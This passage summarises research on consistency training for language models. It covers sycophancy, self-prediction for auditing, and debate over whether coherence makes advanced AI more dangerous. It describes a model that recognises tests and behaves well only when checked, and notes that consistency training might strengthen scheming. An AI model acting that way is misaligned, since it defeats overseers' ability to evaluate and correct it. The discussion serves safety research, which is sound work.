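Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimise for consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when responses are compared. A model might agree with one user that the food additive MSG is harmful and with another that it is safe, and each reply could look reasonable on its own. They trace sycophancy, incomplete logical generalisation and confident errors to this way of training.

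They also argue that judging whether two responses agree is easier than writing a good one, so a language model can do much of the checking. They hope that training on many kinds of consistency will generalise to new kinds, as training on instructions did. This is a conjecture, and the weak transfer from suggested answers to paraphrases is evidence against it.

The proposal includes agreement between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of itself. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, training can reward it for predicting correctly. An auditor could then learn about the model's behaviour by asking it.

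The opposing view is that coherence is part of what would make an advanced AI dangerous. A model with conflicting tendencies might pursue a harmful aim in one conversation and drop it in the next, while a coherent model would pursue it across conversations. On this view, researchers should use coherence training to build models for studying misalignment, but not models for deployment. A counterargument is that if AI systems will become more coherent anyway, researchers have a better chance of noticing problems when the change happens early and gradually.

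Pres and colleagues discuss a related danger. The simplest way for a model to be consistent everywhere may be to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might report that it intends to deceive. This works only if the training covers situations in which the model would misbehave. Otherwise, a model that claims to be safe and acts safely whenever anyone checks would get a perfect consistency score.

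None of these experiments tests that danger directly. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a coherent fault, though they did not study models that scheme or deceive. If they are right, their results on sycophancy suggest that consistency training could strengthen scheming.
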